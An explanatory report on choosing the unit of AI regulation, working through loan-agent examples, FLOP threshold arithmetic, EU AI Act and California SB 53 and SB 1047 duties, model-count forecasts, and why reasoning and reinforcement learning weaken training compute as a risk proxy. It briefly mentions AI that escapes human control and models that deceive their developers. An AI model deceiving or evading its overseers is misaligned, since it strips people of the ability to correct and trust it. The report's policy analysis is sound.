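# Choosing the unit of AI regulation among models, systems, deployments and decisions

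## What a regulatory unit is and how to compare units

Governments regulate artificial intelligence (AI) through many different laws. The European Union has one general statute, the AI Act. In the United States, much of the lawmaking happens in the states, where legislators introduced over 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150, according to Curl and Rozenshtein's *Mapping AI Policy* (2026). The bills cover subjects as varied as deepfakes, biased decision software and AI that escapes human control.

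A regulatory unit is the thing whose properties determine whether a rule applies. Drafters of an AI law could choose a model that took a certain amount of computing to train, a product sold for screening job applicants, a hospital's use of such a product, or the refusal of one person's loan. Their choice largely determines which firms have to comply, which harms the law reaches, and how easily a firm can stay outside it.

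### A refused loan and the chain behind it

Suppose a bank uses an AI agent to process loan applications. An agent is a system in which a model takes actions through tools, over many steps and with little human direction. A software firm built the agent and sells it to the bank. The agent runs on a general-purpose model, one that can do a wide range of tasks and go into many products. The firm did not train this model and pays another company for access to it. The agent opens each application, reads the payslips and bank statements, and recommends approval or refusal. A loan officer sees each recommendation before the bank sends its decision, and one applicant is refused.

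The case is invented, but the chain is typical. The model company and the software firm are both providers, since each builds something and supplies it to others. The bank is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system in its own work. Each party knows a different part of what happened. The model company knows how it trained the model but may not know that anyone uses it for lending. The software firm knows the agent's instructions because it wrote them. The applicant never uses the software and has only a letter. Only the bank has all three of the application, the recommendation and its own lending policy.

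Curl and Rozenshtein describe a longer chain of seven stages: chip makers, cloud providers, data suppliers, model developers, application deployers, enabling platforms and end users. They warn that one company can occupy several stages. Google rents out cloud computing, supplies data through YouTube, develops models and deploys applications. If the bank had written its own agent, it would be both provider and deployer. For this reason, it usually makes sense to attach duties to roles rather than companies. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) adds that exact boundaries along the chain matter mainly for ensuring that an identifiable party bears each obligation.

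Five things in this story could serve as the regulatory unit:

- A model is a trained network, here the general-purpose model that the software firm pays for.
- A system is one or more models together with the interface and other components that let people use them, here the loan agent.
- A deployment is the use of a system by a particular organisation, in a particular setting, for a particular task, here the bank's use of the agent on loan applications.
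- A decision is one outcome for one person, here the refusal.
- A company is the business as a whole, including the activities that have nothing to do with any single model or product.

### Why "AI" makes a poor unit

Schuett (2019), in *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, argued that drafters should not avoid choosing a unit by writing a law that applies to "AI". He separated a law's material scope (what it regulates) from its personal, territorial and temporal scope (who, where and when), and tested whether the word "AI" could define the material scope. From EU and US legal principles and good drafting practice, he drew six requirements for a legal definition. It should not cover too much or too little, and it should be precise, understandable, practicable and flexible enough to survive technical change. Flexibility was the only requirement that existing definitions of AI clearly met.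 For example, a definition based on the ability to achieve goals in the world covers a game-playing program that needs no regulation. It leaves out a self-driving car that cannot reliably recognise pedestrians, because that car fails at its goal.

Schuett would instead start from the risk and define scope by technique, application or capability, preferably in combination. His example is a law on facial recognition systems for law enforcement that use supervised learning. In a revised version of the paper, he observed that the European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act already worked much like this. The term "AI" was an "empty shell", and annexes listing techniques and high-risk uses supplied the substance.

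Schuett rated applications as precise and easy to establish. That is fair for a face-recognition camera but much less so for a general-purpose model, which has no particular application until someone gives it one. Schuett conceded something similar for future systems with human-level general ability, but today's models already raise the difficulty.

In *Regulatory Design Choices for AI*, Aziz Huq (2026) sorts the choices a government makes into a what, a who and a how. The what includes the definition of AI and the layer of technology the law targets, which can be compute, data or models. The who is the regulator, which can be the state itself or a local or international body that it delegates to. The how is the legal form of the rules, which Huq thinks scholars have studied more than the other choices. The choice of regulatory unit falls under the what, though systems, deployments and decisions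 are further downstream than the layers he lists.

### Trigger, duty-holder, duty and timing

Saying that a law "regulates models" or "regulates companies" leaves four questions open: what triggers the rule, who must comply, what they must do, and when someone checks compliance. The answers can involve different objects, as they do in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, an act on catastrophic risks from the most advanced models.

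The act's trigger is a model. A person becomes a "frontier developer" by training a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Starting a training run intending to pass that threshold is enough, so the act can apply before the model exists.

The duty-holder is a company, and its duties depend partly on its revenue. Suppose two firms train identical models just over the act's threshold, one with annual revenue of $100 million and the other with $600 million. Both must publish a basic report when they release the model, and both must report serious incidents. Only the second firm is a "large frontier developer", a category that starts at $500 million in revenue, so only it must also publish a safety framework and summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk. In the full text, reproduced in AGORA's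 *California SB 53* (2025), the civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation applies to large frontier developers alone, so the act sets no fine for the smaller firm if it fails to publish its release report.

The duties extend beyond the model that triggered them. The framework must cover internal governance, the security of unreleased models, and the risks of the firm's internal use of its models. A large developer must also give the staff who work on these risks a way to report dangers anonymously. These duties concern how managers run the firm, so no change to a model would satisfy them.

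Timing varies by duty. The report on a model is due at or before release. The firm must review its framework at least once a year. It must also send the state's emergency office a summary of any assessment of risks from internal use, either every three months or on another reasonable schedule it sets. It must report a serious incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if someone faces an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

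A model triggers the act, but many of its duties cover the whole company. Ball and Ramakrishnan's *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025) had described this kind of hybrid a few months earlier, as a possibly sensible step towards laws triggered by the company. Lawmakers can also change one answer by itself. In 2026 New York replaced its compute-based definition of "large frontier developer" with a revenue test identical to California's, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

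Problems arise when drafters write a duty for one unit and apply it to another. The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report "serious incidents", but its definition of the term was written with AI systems in mind. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* gives the example of an incident that causes no physical damage and so creates no duty to report. The European Commission has tried to fix this with guidelines that extend the term to serious cybersecurity breaches of a model.

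### Proxies and their errors

Lawmakers seldom make the harm itself the trigger for a rule, because they want the rule to apply before anyone gets hurt. They instead use a proxy, an easily measured property that stands in for the risk, such as a driver's age. Ball and Ramakrishnan, who criticize compute thresholds, accept that the law routinely uses proxies and object only to using compute as one. A rule based on a proxy can be what Schuett calls over-inclusive, covering cases that do not need regulation given its objective, or under-inclusive, leaving out cases that do.

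To illustrate the errors, suppose 100 AI products are on the market and 10 of them would do serious harm without controls. The regulator cannot tell which 10 and is considering a strict size test, a looser size test, and a test based on the purpose for which the seller markets the product.

| Trigger | Products covered | Covered needlessly | Harmful products missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict size test | 12 | 6 | 4 |
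| Loose size test | 30 | 21 | 1 |
| Listed purpose | 15 | 6 | 1 |
| Listed purpose, after four harmful sellers reword their marketing | 11 | 6 | 5 |

Loosening the size test reduces missed harms but needlessly regulates more products, so whether it is worthwhile depends on what compliance and missed harms cost. If compliance costs $1 million per product, the strict test costs $12 million plus four missed harms, and the loose test costs $30 million plus one. The loose test is cheaper only if a missed harm costs more than $6 million. Changing the unit can work better than changing the size threshold. The purpose test is cheaper than the loose size test whatever compliance and missed harms cost, and cheaper than the strict one if a missed harm costs more than $1 million.

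Four sellers of harmful products then delete a sentence from their brochures, and the strict size test becomes the cheaper of the two above that same $1 million. A trigger's accuracy when it is drafted is therefore a weak guide to its accuracy a year later, after firms have had time to react.

### Five tests for comparing units

An error count alone is not enough to compare units, so five further tests are useful: how close the unit is to the harm, whether an outsider can observe the trigger, how hard the trigger is to evade, how well it lasts as technology changes, and who bears the regulatory burden. The first four cover the criteria that LawAI recommends in its comments on a draft report on frontier AI policy for California, which are that definitions of covered models should track risk, resist circumvention, and be clear and flexible.

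On closeness, Curl and Rozenshtein's rule of thumb is that interventions get blunter the further upstream they go. The same ability lets a model write phishing emails and honest marketing copy, so restricting the model affects both, while a firm further down the chain can forbid one and allow the other. Closeness matters less where the output is harmful in any setting, as with sexual images of children. It matters most for outputs like loan refusals, which are often lawful and can be wrong only because of their reasons or circumstances.

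A regulator can enforce a law only if the facts the law depends on are observable. If only the firm can tell whether it has met the trigger, the firm in effect chooses whether to be covered. Curl and Rozenshtein contrast a chip shipment that crosses a border, which an official can check, with a company's internal safety practices, which may take a whistleblower or an audit to uncover. They also stress that the certainty of punishment deters far more than its severity. California's SB 53 includes a version of this test. It requires the state's Department of Technology to review the act's definitions every year and consider whether a firm can tell before training that the act will cover it, how complicated it is to determine coverage, and whether anyone besides the developer can verify it.

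Some units are much easier to evade than others. Rewording a brochure takes almost no effort, whereas a developer that trains a model with less computing may lose its lead. A developer could also split itself into several companies to keep each one under a spending threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect that such a split would be obvious in so small an industry, and that courts could respond with existing doctrines that treat linked companies as one. SB 53 counts the revenue of affiliates, presumably to prevent this kind of evasion.

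Triggers also go out of date. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) argues that when duties are written as specific rules, they are easier to enforce but go out of date sooner, while broad principles adapt better but are harder to enforce. Triggers seem to follow the same pattern. A fixed figure such as 10^26 operations sets the same threshold for every firm, but it is probably the first part of SB 53 that will need replacing. The Department of Technology can only recommend a new figure to the Legislature.

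Tort lawyers like to place the burden on the least-cost avoider, the party that can prevent the harm most cheaply. That party can be hard to identify. In Curl and Rozenshtein's example, an AI system gives false medical advice. The developer could have prevented the harm by training the system to be more cautious, the deployer by adding a warning, the platform by adding a label, and the user by checking the advice. When a rule applies before any harm, developers pay first and usually pass the cost on to customers. When it applies afterwards, the victim bears the loss and then has to pursue compensation. The refused applicant is badly placed to do that, with only a letter as evidence and a loss that may be too small to interest a lawyer.

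### Technology or use

Public argument about AI law tends to start with a simpler choice between regulating the technology and regulating its use. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation argued in 2024 that rules on use sound friendlier to markets but often reach much further than rules on the technology, citing the EU AI Act as proof. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz agreed, reasoning that regulators of use must check on everyone's use of everything, while a laboratory can comply with a technology rule by itself.

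In *What GPT-4o illustrates about AI Regulation*, a post in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, Dean Ball divided the regulation of "use" into use rules and conduct rules. A use rule forbids AI in particular from doing a task, as the EU does when it bans systems that infer people's emotions at work or in school. A conduct rule forbids an act such as fraud, whatever tool the offender uses. Ball preferred conduct rules and saw no reason to bar a chatbot from guessing a mood that any colleague may lawfully guess.

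Others have since restated both positions. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) recommends that regulators choose targets by their function and consequences, and rely on technical properties only in narrow circumstances, because criteria such as compute thresholds quickly lose relevance. Leicht argues in *AI Is Not A Product* that policy should target developers and their inputs, partly because product rules do not cover a model that a developer uses only internally.

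People disagree partly because they have different harms in mind. Curl and Rozenshtein point out that the press describes both SB 53 and Colorado's 2024 act as landmark AI legislation, though SB 53 addresses catastrophic risk and the Colorado act addresses discrimination in automated decisions. A catastrophic-risk framework does not help an applicant who was refused a loan, nor does a ban on biased lending address a model that deceives its developer. The disagreement over general-purpose models is harder to resolve, because lawmakers cannot foresee most of their uses and, as Ball and Ramakrishnan argue, users can do little to detect a danger that arose in training.

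## Models covered by the computing used to train them

One way to address the difficulty with general-purpose models is to regulate the model itself. Such a law needs a way to separate a few powerful models from the many ordinary ones, and legislators in the EU and the United States have settled on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. EU rules use thresholds of 10^23 and 10^25 FLOP, and American rules use 10^26.

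### How a developer counts the operations

The law sets a threshold and states which computing counts towards it. The developer estimates its own total, usually before training starts, since it has to plan the run and reserve the chips anyway. If the total passes the threshold, the developer must meet the law's requirements and, in the EU, also notify the regulator.

The estimate is easiest for a dense model, one that uses all of its parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) on every token (a word or piece of a word):

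training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 comes from the two passes that training makes through the network. In the forward pass, the model predicts the next token, and each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, or two operations. The backward pass works out how each parameter should change to improve the prediction. It takes about twice as many operations, or four per parameter.

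For a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, the calculation is 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B is close to this example. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimates from the model's parameter count and dataset size that training it took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

The result is 360 times the lower EU line, 3.6 times the upper one, and a little over a third of the American one. The model would therefore be subject to the heaviest EU duties for general-purpose models, but it would not make its developer a "frontier developer" in California. With 400 billion parameters, the model would pass the upper EU line at about 4 trillion training tokens and the American line at about 42 trillion.

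Many recent models use a mixture-of-experts design, which sends each token through only some of the parameters. For these models, the formula should count only the parameters each token uses. If the model above used 40 billion of its 400 billion parameters on each token, the total would fall to 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP, below the EU's upper threshold.

A developer can also calculate the total from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the speed of each chip, the length of the run, and the share of the chips' capacity that the run used. If it ran 20,000 chips for 60 days, each able to do 10^15 operations a second, and used 35% of that capacity, the total is again about 3.6 × 10^25 operations. A cloud company that rents out the chips also knows most of these figures, so a regulator has a second source for them.

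Under the recitals of the EU AI Act (the explanatory text before its articles), the computing total includes pre-training, fine-tuning, and the generation of synthetic data, meaning training data produced by another model. A model that uses 9 × 10^24 FLOP in pre-training and 2 × 10^24 in fine-tuning crosses the upper threshold, though neither step would do so alone.

### What EU law attaches to each line

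The lower threshold appears in guidelines that the European Commission published in July 2025. According to Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General Purpose AI Obligations*, the Commission gave indicative criteria for deciding which models count as general-purpose rather than an exhaustive method. The main criterion is that a model was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate language, or turn text into images or video. A model that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose, however much computing was used to train it.

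The upper line is in the act itself, and the duties above it are much heavier.

| Training compute | Status in EU law | Main duties of the provider |
|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP or less | Usually not a general-purpose model | None under the act's chapter on these models |
| Above 10^23, with the abilities described above | Usually a general-purpose model | Technical documentation, a copyright policy, a public summary of the training content |
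| Above 10^25 | General-purpose model presumed to have "high impact capabilities", and so to pose systemic risk | All of those, plus notifying the Commission, evaluating the model, assessing and reducing risks, reporting serious incidents, and cybersecurity |

Most of this list comes from the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. The Star's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025) adds that the evaluation duty includes adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave, and that the security duty covers both theft and misuse.

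The 10^25 FLOP threshold is only a legal presumption. The European Commission's *Article 51* says that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", which technical tools and benchmarks are supposed to establish. The act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has these capabilities, so it uses training compute as a proxy for capability and capability as a proxy for risk.

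The European Commission's *Article 52* requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will. Providers can estimate the computing before training starts, so the deadline can pass before the model exists. With the notification, the provider can argue that its model does not pose systemic risk despite the computing used to train it. If the Commission rejects the argument, the heavier duties apply. This is a sensible way to handle a proxy that is sometimes wrong, and it leaves the provider, which knows the model best, to show the error.

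The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the computing threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the act's scientific panel, using the criteria in Annex XIII. According to a recital in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter V*, these include the quality or size of the training data, the number of business and end users, the model's autonomy and scalability, and the tools it has access to. Under the annex as enacted in 2024, a model is presumed to have a large effect on the market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. A provider can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation after six months, and again six months after each refusal.

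Several of these criteria, such as whether a model has users and tools, depend mostly on what happens after training, so the EU can already cover a model because of how it is deployed. For example, the Commission could designate a model trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP because thousands of firms run it as an agent. This is slower than counting compute, since the Commission has to notice the model, gather evidence and defend its decision.

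Providers can use the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, to comply. Its chapters on transparency and copyright are for every provider of a general-purpose model, while the chapter on safety and security is only for the few whose models pose systemic risk, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Signing is voluntary, and a provider may meet its duties another way. Most providers of the most advanced models have signed, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

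A company that signs the code and follows it fully could still face a dispute over whether it complies with the AI Act. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, notes that only harmonised standards, which official European standards bodies write, create a legal presumption of compliance. By that month, the Commission had not yet requested any for general-purpose models.

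### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It does so through its AI Office. The office can request documents and information, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, and order a provider to correct a problem or reduce a risk, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage is higher for companies with turnover above €500 million, which include the largest developers.

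Models already on the market before August 2025 have until 2027 to comply, as Agence Europe's *AI Act obligations officially enter into force in EU* reported. The model rules are still well ahead of the rules for high-risk systems, which the 2026 amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed to December 2027 and August 2028. The amendment left the powers over models in place.

The office used its powers within weeks, sending its first formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose models on 24 August 2026, with additional questions for those whose models pose systemic risk. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer who represents such providers, describes a shift from very cooperative supervision to an expectation that firms have already checked which category they fall into and prepared their documents. The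 office has also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers, and firms that build on other companies' models. As of 28 August, it had not yet pursued any company for misconduct, according to Axios' *Europe's AI Act gets real* (2026).

Staffing constrains the EU AI Office's supervision of these models. Its evaluation unit had 36 people just before its enforcement powers began, according to Stan (2026), *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Pour Demain, a think tank, judged the office's planned staffing and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for the supervision of general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. Reading a model's training compute off a notification takes minutes, but judging whether the provider has assessed the model's risks properly takes people with rare skills, whom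 the developers also want to hire.

### California's SB 1047

California's SB 1047, which Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024 and which never took effect, was the clearest American proposal to base regulation on the model itself. It took its threshold of 10^26 operations from President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which used that number to decide which developers had to report to the federal government. As introduced, the bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, as well as models that performed about as well as one trained on that scale in 2024.

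Amendments later dropped the performance clause and added a cost threshold. In the version the Legislature passed in August 2024, the computing also had to cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices when training began. Coverage did not depend on the company's size or what it meant to sell the model for.

The cost test was partly meant to reassure start-ups, but it also allowed the bill's threshold to change over time. The chips from the earlier example deliver 3.5 × 10^14 useful operations a second, so training with 10^26 operations takes about 79 million chip-hours. At $2 an hour, that costs about $159 million, so the compute test alone decides whether the bill applies. At $1 an hour, it costs $79 million, and a developer could use up to about 1.26 × 10^26 operations before the bill applied. As computing got cheaper, the threshold would have risen without anyone amending the law,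 unlike one set only as a fixed number of operations.

Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to write a safety protocol and be able to shut the model down fully. Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. The bill would also have required yearly outside audits and given developers 72 hours to report a safety incident.

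Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his veto message he objected to regulating models by size and cost, since smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting or for critical decisions. This second objection is about the choice of unit, so changing the threshold would not have met it. A year later he signed SB 53, which kept the threshold of 10^26 operations but attached many of its duties to the company.

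### The case for the model as the unit

The argument for these rules is that dangerous new abilities tend to appear first in the models that took the most computing to train. Only a few firms can afford that much computing, and they can measure it before they release a model. If this is right, a rule covering a few dozen models can address a danger early, in the model itself instead of in every product built on it, without regulating anyone else.

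In October 2023, Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and Timothy Fist of the Center for a New American Security made an early version of this case, after workshops that included staff from Microsoft and OpenAI as technical contributors. They argued that training compute correlates strongly with ability for a given type of model, and that it is fairly easy to define, measure and verify. But they did not expect compute thresholds to be a complete solution over the longer term.

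Training compute does correlate with ability, and Epoch AI relies on this correlation to estimate the training compute of models whose developers have disclosed too little. It is much harder to say how closely ability follows training compute today, when developers have other ways to improve a model, and most objections to using compute as a proxy start from this uncertainty.

The claim that few firms are involved holds up fairly well. In mid-2025 Epoch AI listed 33 publicly disclosed models that it estimated were trained with at least 10^25 FLOP. They came from 12 companies, few enough for a regulator to know by name, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic accounted for 19 of the models. But the 12 already included the oil company Saudi Aramco, which few people would have named as a frontier developer, and the start-up Inflection, which had two models on the list.

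Toner and Fist liked that a compute threshold automatically exempts small developers, because the largest training runs then cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. That exemption weakens as computing gets cheaper. With the chips from the earlier example, 10^25 operations would cost about $16 million at $2 per chip-hour and $8 million at $1, which a medium-sized company could pay.

A developer can count a model's training compute to within a modest error before release. This is a large advantage over a trigger based on abilities, which nobody knows for certain until the model exists and someone has tested it. Outsiders' estimates of training compute are much less certain. Epoch AI rates its estimates as high-precision for only 9 of the 33 models, and it had a figure reported directly by the developer for just one, Inflection-2. It thought another 22 models were probably under the line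 but could not rule out that they were over it.

Epoch AI had to infer some models' training compute from their benchmark scores. When it tested this method on models whose true compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. That is accurate enough for studying trends but not for applying a legal threshold. For example, the method put Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B at 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, above the EU threshold, when the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24, below it. A regulator that relied on outside estimates would sometimes wrongly accuse a firm of exceeding the threshold.

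The AI Office therefore needs its power to demand documents, and a second source of information would help it greatly. Toner and Fist suggested light duties on the companies that run large data centres, including checks on customers who use very large quantities of computing. They also warned that strict duties above a threshold give developers a reason to count their computing in ways that keep them below it. They compared this to American banking, where a rule that institutions must report transactions above $10,000 led many people to split large payments into smaller ones.

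The main appeal of regulating models is that they come before the products built on them. Suppose a developer discovers that its model will explain how to make a nerve agent. Fixing the model fixes every product that calls it, including products the developer has never heard of. A regulator working through products would have to find each seller and persuade it to add a filter. A rule on models can also apply before any product exists, while the developer uses the model only internally.

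Regulating a model through its developer works only while the developer controls the model. Once a developer publishes a model's weights (its parameters), anyone can copy and alter them, and the developer's later corrections don't reach the copies. For open-weight models, the only point of control is the decision to publish, so regulation depends almost entirely on duties that apply before release.

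Regulating AI upstream, at the model, does not help with harms that depend on context, such as an unfair loan refusal, which the model company could not fix by changing the model. The case for regulating models is strongest for dangers that are much the same whoever uses the model.

### How many models cross the lines

A trigger that is meant to catch a few models has to go on catching a few. Two forecasts from spring 2025 suggested that the existing lines would not. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, projected the number of models above each threshold. Their median forecasts, counting all models up to each date, were:

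| By the end of | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 | 7 |
| 2026 | 77 | 24 |
| 2028 | 165 | 81 |

The forecast is uncertain, ranging from 103 to 306 models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. The number of new models crossing a fixed threshold is also expected to rise every year, so the total would grow faster each year.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) reached similar numbers by a different method. It projected the size of each year's largest training run from investment, chip prices and the length of runs, then assumed that the sizes of that year's other models would be distributed below it as in the past. Its median projection was about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, compared with Kumar and Manning's 24 for almost the same date, and 235 by the start of 2030. A conservative scenario,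 in which investment stalls after the clusters now under construction, gave 61 models by 2030, and an aggressive one gave 528.

So far the forecasts look about right, perhaps a little low. Epoch AI's mid-2025 list had 33 models, plus 22 that it could not rule out, so between 33 and 55 publicly known models had passed 10^25 FLOP with half the year still to go. Kumar and Manning's forecast of 45 for the end of the year is near the middle of that range. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that observers expected tens of models to pass the threshold in the coming months, which fits Kumar and Manning's forecast of 32 more models in 2026.

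These counts are not the same as the number of models the law covers. Epoch AI counts a family of models built on one training run as a single model, so DeepSeek's V3 and R1, a reasoning model made by training V3 further, count once. A regulator may have to treat some modified models as new ones. Epoch AI also leaves out models that companies have never announced. The Commission does not appear to have published the official figure, which is the number of models that providers have notified to it. Article 52 requires the Commission to publish and update a list of models with systemic risk, subject to the protection of trade secrets, as Mishcon de Reya's *Article 52* sets out.

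Growth in the number of models above 10^25 FLOP would not matter if that threshold marked a fixed level of danger. A model that could help someone build a weapon in 2024 can still do so in 2028, even if many other models can too by then. Toner and Fist distinguished "frontier" models in this sense, meaning any model above some level of risk, from the more ordinary sense of models at the cutting edge. They thought rules for the cutting edge were more feasible, since those rules were meant to give governments a view of what nobody had yet seen.

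The EU act's computing threshold fits awkwardly with its definition of high-impact capabilities. The act defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models, a standard that rises as models improve, but it presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. If the computing used in the largest training runs keeps growing by a factor of 4.6 a year, the trend that Epoch AI extrapolates, it will increase tenfold relative to any fixed threshold every 18 months. xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, took an estimated 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, 46 times the EU threshold. A model that just passes 10^25 today is nowhere near the most advanced, so its provider would have a good argument for rebutting the presumption.

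One fix is to set the threshold relative to the largest training run so far. Kumar and Manning found that a rule covering every model within a factor of ten of the largest would catch a steady 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028. This would make the regulator's workload predictable, but developers would have less certainty, because whether a new model was covered would depend on what a competitor had trained, perhaps in secret. Dangerous models could also drop out of scope merely because someone had built a larger one.

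The other fix is to raise the threshold, which the Commission has the power to do. Article 51 directs it to amend the threshold by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, when necessary to reflect the state of the art. In December 2024 the Commission wrote in *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) that such updates are meant to ensure that the threshold continues to single out the most advanced models, and that it might add further thresholds. An internal note from early 2026 listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities and gave lower priority to work on the other systemic-risk criteria, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Bertuzzi reported that by April experts and EU governments had urged an update, but the Commission had not committed to one.

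The threshold is still 10^25 floating-point operations in the consolidated text of 27 July 2026, which includes the Digital Omnibus, and there is no sign of a delegated act since. If Kumar and Manning's median estimate for the end of 2026 is right, the 36 people in the evaluation unit would have about 77 models to watch, roughly two each, and many of those models are probably years behind the ones that worry them most.

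## Where training compute stops tracking risk

A regulator can tolerate a long list of covered models as long as the dangerous ones are on it. For training compute to identify those models, more compute has to make a model more capable, and more capability has to make it more dangerous. The link between compute and capability was strong while developers improved their models mainly by enlarging pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) explains why this suited regulators. Scaling laws, which relate the size of a training run to the quality of the model's predictions, let officials estimate roughly what a model could do before its developer had built it. Large runs also needed scarce chips, so officials could find the developers by tracking the chips.

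Developers have since found other ways to improve a model. They can let it compute for longer when it answers, train it by trial and error after pretraining, use better algorithms and data, or train it on a stronger model's outputs. Better rules for counting compute can account for some of these methods but not all.

### Computing spent when the model runs

Answering a question requires only the forward pass, which takes about two operations per active parameter for each token. The mixture-of-experts model from the earlier example has 40 billion active parameters, so it uses about 8 × 10^13 operations to write a 1,000-token answer. If it first writes 100,000 tokens of reasoning, it uses about 8 × 10^15, a hundred times as many. Its training total is 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP in both cases, and the EU and American thresholds use only this total.

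Ball and Ramakrishnan date the change in model ability to September 2024, when OpenAI released o1, which works through a problem at length before answering and does better on many tasks when it has more time. OpenAI's far smaller o1-mini beat many leading models at mathematics and coding, yet Ball and Ramakrishnan think it almost certainly fell below the 10^26 training-compute threshold in California's SB 1047.

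Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, compared the gain from this kind of reasoning to a 100,000-fold improvement in efficiency. The gain can't be that large on every task, since extra time does not give a model facts it never learned. But even a hundredfold gain would make the thresholds unreliable. The model in the example is below the EU's upper threshold, yet it would match one trained with 3.6 × 10^26 FLOP, well above the American threshold.

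Changing how training compute is counted would not capture the extra compute a model uses to reason after training ends. The user decides how much of this compute to use, so the same model is more capable when a government uses it than when a student does. Developers can test models with a large reasoning budget before release, and a law could require this, but if the law relied on a training-compute threshold, the requirement would apply only to models above it.

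### Reinforcement learning after pretraining

In reinforcement learning, a developer has the model attempt tasks, such as writing code that must pass a test, and adjusts it to make successful attempts more likely. The EU and California both count this computing as training compute, but an operation used for reinforcement learning has recently added much more ability than one used for pretraining.

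OpenAI's GPT-5 is the best-known case. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), OpenAI very likely trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, released six months earlier. Yet GPT-5 was better at many useful tasks, including coding and search. Each earlier generation of GPT had used about 100 times as much compute as the one before.

Until about September 2024, most developers of language models used 100 times as much computing for pretraining as for everything after it. Epoch AI estimates that the new methods let a developer cut pretraining by a factor of about ten and get the same performance. In its example, a developer that once spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on later training could now spend $20 million and $2 million. If the chips from the earlier example cost $2 an hour, the first budget buys about 1.3 × 10^26 operations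 and the second about 1.4 × 10^25. The two models would perform equally well, but only the first would cross the American threshold.

The pretraining loss figures that OpenAI published for its models in November 2026 support the same conclusion. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, before any reinforcement learning. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that GPT-4o and the later reasoning model o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and that much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, finds little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. He concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from training after pretraining and from the move to reasoning models.

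Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that three of its four measures of AI ability sped up at around the time developers adopted reasoning, heavier reinforcement learning and more computing power when models are used. These changes came within a few months of each other, so the data don't show how much each one contributed.

Reinforcement learning may have disrupted the link between training compute and ability only temporarily. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers could increase the compute used for reinforcement learning tenfold every four months. Starting from 1% of pretraining compute, it would equal pretraining compute after eight months, and further increases would then noticeably raise the total. For this reason, Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to need more training compute than GPT-5. If so, legislators could set a new threshold that reflects the changed relationship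 between compute and ability.

Reinforcement learning also affects the link between a model's ability and the danger it poses. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that some future risks, such as a model deceiving its developer, may depend more on the training technique than on the amount of compute. Measures of training compute add up operations regardless of which technique used them.

### Better algorithms and data

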